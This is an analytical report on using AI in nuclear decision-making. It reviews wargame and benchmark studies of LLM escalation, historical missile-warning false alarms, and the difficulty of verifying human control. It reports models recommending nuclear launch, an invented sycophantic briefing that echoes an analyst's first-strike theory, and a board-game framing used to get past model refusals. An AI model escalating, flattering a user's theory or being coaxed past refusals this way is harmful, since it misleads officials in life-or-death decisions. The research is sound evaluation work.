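In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at a military target. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

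All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the game's random accidents turned it into an all-out attack.

Payne's rules encouraged much of this escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. A model that escalates under those rules may simply be playing well, and a person might escalate too.

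Rivera and colleagues' game partly answers this objection. It had no winner, and disarming improved some of a country's scores, yet the models kept building up their forces. But the researchers gave several countries conflicting goals, so even the "neutral" opening contained reasons to compete.

Another objection is that playing a leader is different from advising one. A model that plays a ruthless premier may just be writing a convincing character, and Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

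*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) answers both objections better than the games do, because its test, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, has no score to win and asks for a recommendation. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They collected about 380,000 answers by giving each prompt five times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

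In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. A threat can be dangerous advice too. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves, which included both threats and strikes.

The benchmark is limited because models had to choose from a fixed list that did not include consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached.

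### One model in three experiments

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested what nine models would advise when a nuclear launch always won and the opponent could not retaliate. The models advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed country, in the last round of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

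GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending an option in a crisis, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Leading a country, with no deadline | Used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in 17% of games |
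| Payne | Leading a country, with a deadline | Used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in every game |
| Touchent | Advising a side that wins by launching | Recommended launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows use different units, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. Even so, the results vary too much for a single percentage to describe how aggressive GPT-5.2 is.

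The effect of deadlines is worrying because a president deciding whether to launch on warning would face one. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines than for those without. In some of them, the player's country also faced destruction, so the time limit may not be what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer generations of models than those in these studies, so the exact percentages probably no longer apply. The finding that results depend on the set-up is more likely to still hold, because it appears in models from both 2024 and 2026.

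### Compared with human experts

People also escalate in war games, so a model's record means little without a human record to compare it with. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

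Between the two rounds, a new American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Even after a de-escalatory first round, human teams had a 65% chance of taking aggressive action in the second. The figure for the models ranged from 73% for GPT-4 to 86% for GPT-4o. There were only 48 human teams, so the difference between them and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so on this measure the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so it is hard to call them simply more aggressive.

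The discussions differed more clearly. Human players argued, while the simulated ones made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. A staff that used such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would get much the same opinion from each one.

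The comparison is old and concerned a conventional clash. The 2026 benchmark includes no human answers, so it is unclear whether current models would give more aggressive nuclear advice than experts would.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so at normal settings the same question can produce different advice.

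In the 2026 benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis prompts. The rate was 72% for Gemini and 25% for DeepSeek. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but this seems to explain little of the variation, because models picked each position in the list about equally often.

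Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If three offices each ask it once, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. An officer who wants that recommendation and asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting it at least once. Anyone who sees only the answer the officer chose will not know about the others.

Consistency would not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

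Language models also give inconsistent advice when they answer in their own words. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that all five models tested gave recommendations that differed in substance as well as wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers varied more when the models responded to a general description of a crisis than to a particular incident, probably because a general description leaves more reasonable options. If so, models may be least reliable on the broad questions that intelligence staffs often face, such as what a rival intends.

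### Wording, language and country

Touchent's experiment shows that changing the language can alter a model's advice, even though language seems unrelated to strategy. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13%. Five of the nine models, however, recommended launching most of the time in every language.

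Touchent then told Claude which language to write its analysis in. With an English prompt, Claude recommended launching in 93% of runs when it wrote the analysis in English and in 37% when it wrote in Japanese. Neither a poor translation of the prompt nor a difference in the reward for launching can explain that drop, because the prompt stayed in English and the reward was the same in both cases. Telling Claude to write in English also seems to have raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction did not mention war.

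Telling a model to be careful can make it more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without three priorities from the president: protecting American personnel, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when it was given these priorities.

More obvious pressure had a smaller effect in the 2026 benchmark. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models did not change significantly.

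The country receiving the advice made more difference. In otherwise identical crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an analyst who asked a model to predict North Korea's next move might get an answer shaped by the same tendency and mistake it for a conclusion drawn from the latest reports.

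*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about foreign policy in general and found a different pattern. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B were more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two benchmarks measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But a user who learned in 2025 to correct for overly aggressive advice to the United States could have made the wrong correction a year later.

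### What the models may have learned from their training

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than how they calm down. Payne adds that the Cold War literature often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested them, and the companies that built the models do not disclose their training data.

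Touchent's results give some indirect support for the idea that training text matters. In Japanese, Claude wrote of "moral cost" and millions of lives, although the prompt contained no such words. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

GPT-4-Base's record suggests that training after the first stage also affects how a model behaves. Developers usually have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Payne thinks this may explain GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines.

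The same method can teach a model to agree with its user, because people often prefer answers that support their views. AI researchers call this sycophancy. The crisis studies reveal little about it. The 2026 benchmark included a local official's opinion in every question on arms control and on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. It did not test the same questions without the opinion, so it cannot show whether the opinion influenced the models. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the model was agreeing with characters it had written itself, not with a user.

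### How a question can return as an assessment

Sycophancy and sensitivity to wording could combine in an ordinary piece of staff work. Suppose a country called Red moves 20 mobile missile launchers out of their bases. An analyst who suspects an attack gives a language model twelve reports and writes, "Red is dispersing its launchers ahead of a possible first strike. Summarise the evidence for the commander." Two of the reports mention cancelled leave, and another mentions an exercise that Red announced months ago. The model produces this invented briefing:

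> Red has dispersed 20 mobile launchers, which is consistent with preparing for a first strike. Cancelled leave at two bases supports this assessment. Red calls the activity an exercise, but this could be cover. Confidence in this assessment is moderate.

The launchers, the leave and the exercise were all in the reports, but the analyst introduced the idea of a first strike. Asking for "evidence" also made the model more likely to select whatever fitted that theory. If the analyst had asked what could explain the movements, the model would probably have put the exercise first.

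The briefing then goes to the commander without the analyst's question, under the heading "AI review of twelve reports". The commander has already heard the analyst's theory and now seems to have a second opinion that supports it. Suppose the commander first put the chance of attack at 10% and treats each independent opinion as tripling the odds. One opinion raises the estimate to 25%, and a second to 50%. Because the model only repeated the analyst's view, the commander should have stopped at 25%.

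None of the experiments described here tested a model on summarising intelligence reports, although staffs are more likely to want summaries than a choice between a threat and a strike. The example shows how the error could happen, but nobody has measured how often it does.

### Whether better instructions are enough

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is exaggerated. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, with ten runs per setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and stopped nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Giving it a fifty-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

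They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their experiment shows that some earlier results depended on careless settings, but it used one small model, which still escalated somewhat under every setting. And if a few dozen words can more than halve escalation, a few dozen others could presumably increase it. A low temperature mainly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which may be wrong.

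An intelligence summary should aim for accuracy rather than less escalation. A model that always looked for signs of de-escalation could play down a real attack, just as the analyst's question exaggerated an imaginary one.

A more useful precaution would be to ask the model each question twice with opposite assumptions, for example that Red is preparing an attack and that Red is holding an exercise. If the model's conclusion changes with the assumption, it does not come from the reports. Staff could also attach the original question to every summary, so that a commander could see whether the idea of a first strike came from the staff or the model.

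A government would need to run such tests on the systems its staff use. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model given standing instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain versions they tested. The government would also need to repeat the tests whenever a developer replaced the model, since a new version might respond differently to the same question.

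## Would AI reduce false alarms and give leaders more time?

Warning systems raised false alarms long before anyone proposed adding AI to them. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly two a week, at which American duty officers discussed a possible threat to North America. The officers held another 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections and changes to the sensors. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the final stage, when the president joins.

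In two of those four cases, the sensors had detected something real. One was a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and the other was a Soviet training launch that included a missile apparently heading for the United States. Computer faults caused the other two alarms, when there was nothing in the sky.

AI can help more with the first kind of error. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile, and it might well have recognised the spent rocket. The best-known American false alarms, however, were caused by the two computer faults.

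### The test data of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes.

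The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its new computers, and the data somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the air force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre to keep test data from entering the live system again.

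AI could easily have made this alarm more convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display matched what operators expected of an all-out attack. Software trained on simulated attacks might have classified this one as a near-perfect match. A program that compared the display with the raw sensor data would have exposed the error, but ordinary software can do that without AI.

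The Soviet Union had a similar accident in January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. Podvig reports that the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.

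### The faulty chip of 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

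The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD could not see the messages it was sending.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

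Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received a 3 a.m. call warning of 250 missiles, then another warning of 2,200. He was a minute from waking the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the story, if accurate, fits the chip failure better.

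The Department of Defense said the sensors and the main NORAD computer had worked without error. The fault came afterwards, so better interpretation of sensor data would have made no difference. Agahi suggests using AI to spot unusual readings from faulty equipment, and something similar might have found the chip sooner. NORAD chose simpler remedies, adding error checks, a screen showing its outgoing messages, and a different format for line tests. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

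These measures dealt with the known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that false events continued. New equipment can bring new faults, and testing it can cause alarms, as testing did in November 1979 and on 6 June 1980. Developers would need to test a learning system every time they retrained it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

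Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. The system had entered service nine months earlier. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. Podvig reports that investigators attributed the false alarm to software that processed the signal incorrectly in difficult light.

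Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image did not confirm a launch. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and that such a new system might be wrong. He reported a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

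Podvig's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022) points out that the popular account of Petrov saving the world assumes the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. The original alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig thinks senior officers would have recognised it as false anyway. In the worst case, they might have sent the preliminary command, which makes a launch possible but does not order one. Forden describes a more worrying case, in which the sunlight produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five. Petrov would then have lost one of his main reasons for doubting the alarm.

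This is the case where AI would most plausibly have helped, because the software misinterpreted sensor data. A program trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have distinguished them from rocket flames. But Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service, so there may have been no examples to train on. The Soviet Union apparently responded by placing satellites in a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a glare-free view.

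### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched there before. A Russian radar detected it, and the warning system seems to have raised an alarm. According to Forden, it looked to the radar crew like a missile launched from an American submarine that could explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars.

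The main failure was probably in communication. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice does not seem to have reached the radar operators. Forden infers that Russia's satellites helped expose the error, because they would have shown no missiles leaving American silos. The rocket was also flying away from Russia.

Accounts of the danger differ widely. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig finds no account of Russian leaders issuing even the preliminary command. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig doubts it, partly because there is some evidence that aides demonstrated the device to him only after the incident.

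AI could have helped modestly here. Norway's notice included the areas where the rocket might fall, to warn ships. A program that collected such notices and matched them with radar tracks could have identified the rocket. But a program that judged the track alone might have done worse than the radar crew, because the rocket was unlike anything launched from that site before.

People eventually recognised all four alarms as false, and they have caught other errors. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and only one obeyed. This record is encouraging, but if a failure had started a nuclear war, probably nobody would have been left to record it. Soviet operators also knew that their equipment was unreliable, and the experiments on trust suggest that officers might be less suspicious of software that was nearly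 always right.

### Why an accurate sensor can still be wrong most of the time

Even if software makes a sensor extremely accurate, the chance that an alarm means a real attack still depends on how rare attacks are. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose an attack is under way in one out of every million equal windows of time, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 100,000 windows. In 100 million windows there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven, or 9%, would be real.

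| Situation | Real attacks reported | False reports | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 99.9 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 99.8 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but shared software makes it repeat half of the first one's false alarms | 99.8 | 500 | 17% |
| One sensor raises an alarm, and analysts assume an attack in one window out of 10,000 | 9,990 | 1,000 | 91% |

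An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of an alarm during an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. For the first sensor, that is 0.999 ÷ 0.00001, or about 100,000. If an independent second sensor also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by about 100,000 again. But if shared software gives the second sensor a 50% chance of repeating the first sensor's false alarm, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about two.

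Even if the second sensor repeated only one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, agreement between them would mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 99.99%. The chance that both were wrong would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in eleven.

Better software could therefore make the whole system less safe. Suppose a new program cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one per million windows, but because both sensors use it, the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Both sensors would then give a false alarm in the same window about once in two million windows, compared with once in ten billion when they were less accurate but independent. This is a 5,000-fold increase, and testing each sensor separately would show only the improvement in accuracy.

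### Keeping the evidence separate

The 1979 alarm shows how easily people can mistake repetition for confirmation. The same test data appeared on screens in several places at once, which, as Wright notes, is why the warning did not look like a local fault. In 1980 the command posts received different numbers only because the chip changed them at random. If it had sent everyone the same number, officers would have lost one of their three clues that the alarm was false.

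At the time, American satellites and a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as to NORAD for processing, so an officer could compare NORAD's conclusion with the original reports. Other radars sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts could not check its conclusions from those radars in the same way.

A state that used AI could keep satellite and radar warnings separate by analyzing each with a different program. A third program could combine their results, as long as nobody counted its output as another confirmation. In 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources. Such a tool might find connections that analysts would miss, but it makes separate displays for each source more important.

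People can also destroy independence. A radar officer who already knows about a satellite alarm may interpret a faint echo as a missile.

### What a crisis does to the calculation

The last row of the table has the same sensor as the first, but analysts think an attack is 100 times as likely before the alarm sounds. That difference alone raises their estimate of the chance of an attack after the alarm from 9% to 91%.

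This would be correct if the analysts had good evidence, such as reliable intelligence that the enemy had ordered a strike. But if the tension came from a misread exercise or a biased score like VRYAN's, the true chance of an attack might still be one in a million. The analysts would then believe that ten out of eleven alarms were real, when only one in eleven was.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks American officers might have reacted more strongly in 1979 or 1980 if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Petrov's judgement is impressive partly because he considered a surprise attack unlikely even though relations were tense in 1983.

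The software's result could hide this assumption. If a program's estimate of a 91% chance of attack already accounts for political tension, a president who then thinks "and relations are terrible" will count the tension twice. Officers would need to see the estimate from before the alarm, what it was based on, and how much the sensor data changed it. A president could then also ask how the result would change if the crisis analysts were wrong.

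### Whether faster software would leave more time to decide

Supporters of AI in warning also hope it will give leaders more time. On Blair's timeline, an American president's briefing begins at about minute 9, and the order to launch silo-based missiles must come by about minute 17. If software could do all the earlier work instantly, the briefing could start at minute 1, which would double the president's time from 8 minutes to 16.

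That is the most software could achieve, and the extra minutes would come before the radars detect the missiles, which happens between minutes 10 and 15. The president would still have only two to seven minutes with evidence from both kinds of sensor. Software can't make the radar evidence arrive sooner, because its timing depends on where the missiles are.

Supporters of AI have a stronger case when the warning is false. Forden estimates that each of the four alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes. During the 1980 alarm, officers spent part of that time trying to find the source of the strange data. Software that compared the displays with the sensors and traced each message could find it in seconds, leaving officers more time to consider whether an attack made sense.

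This partly answers Amoroso and colleagues, who argue that people would spend the time saved checking the AI. An officer can quickly confirm that a display shows missiles and the radar does not, but would need much longer to find out why a learning system had classified a faint signal as an attack.

Sceptics also expect commanders to use the saved time to move faster. Their best recent evidence comes from conventional war. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war with Iran, which greatly reduced targeting time. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike alone cannot show whether the software, the intelligence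 or haste was to blame.

Anonymous sources quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said that automation had raised Israel's output of possible targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, while superiors pressed for more. If this is accurate, faster software gave people more decisions to make instead of more time for each one.

These cases from conventional war are good evidence that organisations may use faster tools to increase their pace, but weak evidence about what a president would do with three extra minutes. An army choosing targets can always use a saved hour to find more of them, and its deadlines can come from a commander who wants more strikes. A president facing a reported nuclear attack has one main decision to make, and the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. Commanders in a conventional war can also stop after a mistake and change their procedures, which a president may not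 be able to do after a nuclear launch.

American early warning is a closer comparison. In the early 1960s, radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. The satellites that followed gave 25 to 30 minutes. The extra time made it more practical to launch before the warheads landed, and by the late 1970s launching under attack had become part of American war planning. This gave leaders a new deadline, which used up some of the time they had gained. Blair thought it also weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was really in progress.

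The satellites were only one cause of that plan, and they also did a great deal of good. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes their most important function as assuring policymakers that nobody had launched missiles. AI could similarly expose false alarms sooner, but it could also persuade a government that launching on warning was safe enough to adopt. That risk matters for China as it improves its own warning system.

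### Ending launch on warning

A president who did not plan to launch on warning would not face the deadline at minute 17. Waiting until the first warheads were due to land, between minutes 27 and 30, would add 10 to 13 minutes, while perfect software could add about 8. The minutes gained by waiting would also be more useful, because both kinds of sensor should have reported by then. The president would know the warning was false if no explosions followed, and submarines could still retaliate hours later if they did.

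The Soviet Union apparently relied on this approach. Podvig's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture* (2019) draws on notes by Gennady Khromov, an official who worked on Soviet strategic programmes. Khromov distinguished three responses: launching before any warhead landed, after the first explosions while the attack continued, or after the attack ended. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on the first. Its leaders would use the warning time to prepare, but could order retaliation only after nuclear explosions on their territory.

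They had practical reasons for waiting. Geography prevented Soviet radars from detecting missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision, and satellites did not solve that problem, so the Soviet military planned to retaliate with whatever survived. According to one document's estimate, only about 15% of Soviet mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the 1980s the military also strengthened its missiles so that they could launch after nearby nuclear explosions. Khromov said this programme cost as much as building hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

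This account depends heavily on a few insiders, and Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning. Current Russian policy is less clear. In 2024 Russia widened its nuclear doctrine to cover reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons, as well as ballistic missiles. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw no reason to think that current strategies had dropped launch on warning, but Podvig doubts that the basic Soviet procedure has changed.

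Waiting would have drawbacks for the United States besides losing silo-based missiles and the deterrent value that Chambers and colleagues see in being able to launch them. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. A government that decided to wait would therefore need communications that could survive an attack and clear rules for who would take over if the president died.

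A less drastic option is de-alerting, which means making missiles take longer to launch. *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk* reports that experts proposed such measures after the Cold War because a state that can launch on warning might launch because of mistaken information. De-alerting would physically prevent a hurried launch instead of relying on the president's self-control, as a policy of waiting would. But in a crisis, states could race to make their missiles ready again.

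False alarms would do harm even if no state launched on warning. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, and an official could not promise that they wouldn't. AI that prevented some of these alerts would be valuable, and without launch on warning its mistakes would be less likely to start a war.

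## Can human control be verified, especially in a crisis?

If a state gave up launch on warning, an AI mistake would be less dangerous, but a rival would still want to know how much of the launch process the state had left to machines. Finding out would require verification, which means using evidence to check that a state does what it says. Saltini and Pan write that even if every nuclear state promised human control, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments".

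The difficulty of verifying human control depends on what a state claims. It may claim that there is no automatic route to launch, meaning that no setting lets software fire missiles without a person. It may claim only that a person approves each launch. Or it may claim that this person has a real choice, with independent information, enough time and the freedom to refuse. A state can prove one of these claims and still fail to meet another. For example, a crew could show visitors a working approval step while a second program that can send the same order without the crew is switched off for the day. One demonstration can show that the approval step exists, but the state would have to open up its whole system to rule out an automatic route.

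How well human control can be verified also depends on who is checking. A government can inspect its own software and question its own officers. An ally sees what its partner chooses to show it, which is occasionally extensive. Canadian officers at NORAD, for example, can watch how the command assesses a warning, although Canada has no part in an American launch decision. An adversary invited to inspect has to assume that its hosts have staged whatever they show it. The hosts have good reason to show little, because evidence that reassures a rival, such as where the approving officers sit and how long they take, would also help the rival prevent retaliation.

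| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Who could see the evidence | How quickly the claim could become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic route to launch exists | A review of all software, wiring and standing orders, or a physical gap that only a person can close | The state itself, and perhaps a trusted ally | Seconds if a setting is enough, weeks or more if it takes new wiring |
| A person approves each launch | Published procedures, demonstrations and sealed records of approvals | The state and its allies, and an adversary in part | Minutes, if leaders switch to another mode |
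| That person has a real choice | Exercises with planted errors, and records of what officers saw and whether any of them refused | The state itself, and an ally that shares the warning centre | During a single crisis, with no change to the equipment |

The times are rough judgements, since no state publishes such figures. The claim about a real choice matters most for preventing a mistaken launch, and it is also the claim an adversary is least able to check.

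### Why this is harder than counting missiles

Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that experts built a detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can also measure how enriched the uranium is, and so whether it suits a power station or a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, however, that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computing.

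Inspectors can also detect banned missiles by random sampling. Suppose a state has 500 missiles and secretly makes 50 of them a banned type. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Nothing comparable works for launch software, because a single hidden program could control all 500 missiles, and an officer could carry a copy of it in a pocket.

Software also changes faster than hardware. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They are somewhat reassured that a useful autonomous weapon would need large-scale testing, which a state would struggle to hide. That reassurance hardly applies to nuclear launch.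 Missiles already respond to coded orders, so engineers could stay indoors and use simulated messages to test a program that sends those orders.

The quality of a judgement is even harder to observe. Two officers might each look at a screen for 40 seconds and confirm an attack, one after comparing the satellite and radar reports and the other after simply trusting the software. The log would show the same button pressed after the same delay for both.

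Before anyone can check a promise, both governments must also mean the same thing by it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds little clarity about national positions or terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear states are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle of human control. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that definitions are tedious but critical. If a state that promised "human control" had an officer watching a countdown, but its rival thought the term required an officer's approval, an inspector could not say whether the state had broken its promise.

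### Published doctrine and exchanged descriptions

The simplest evidence is what a state publishes about itself, and resolution 80/23 calls for nuclear states to publish such information. Published doctrine proves little on its own, but it is worth more when it is detailed, because detailed statements are easier to disprove. A single intercepted message could contradict a government's claim that warning software never changes the readiness of its missiles, whereas almost nothing a spy could discover would contradict a government that says only that humans remain in control.

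*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) lists questions that the American promise leaves open. May an officer hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must a person first understand the data and reach their own judgement? Do people have to see the raw data or only the conclusion? If software detects a missile being fuelled, should the screen read "fueling" or "preparing to launch"? If a government answered these questions in public, its legislators, auditors and rivals would have something definite to check.

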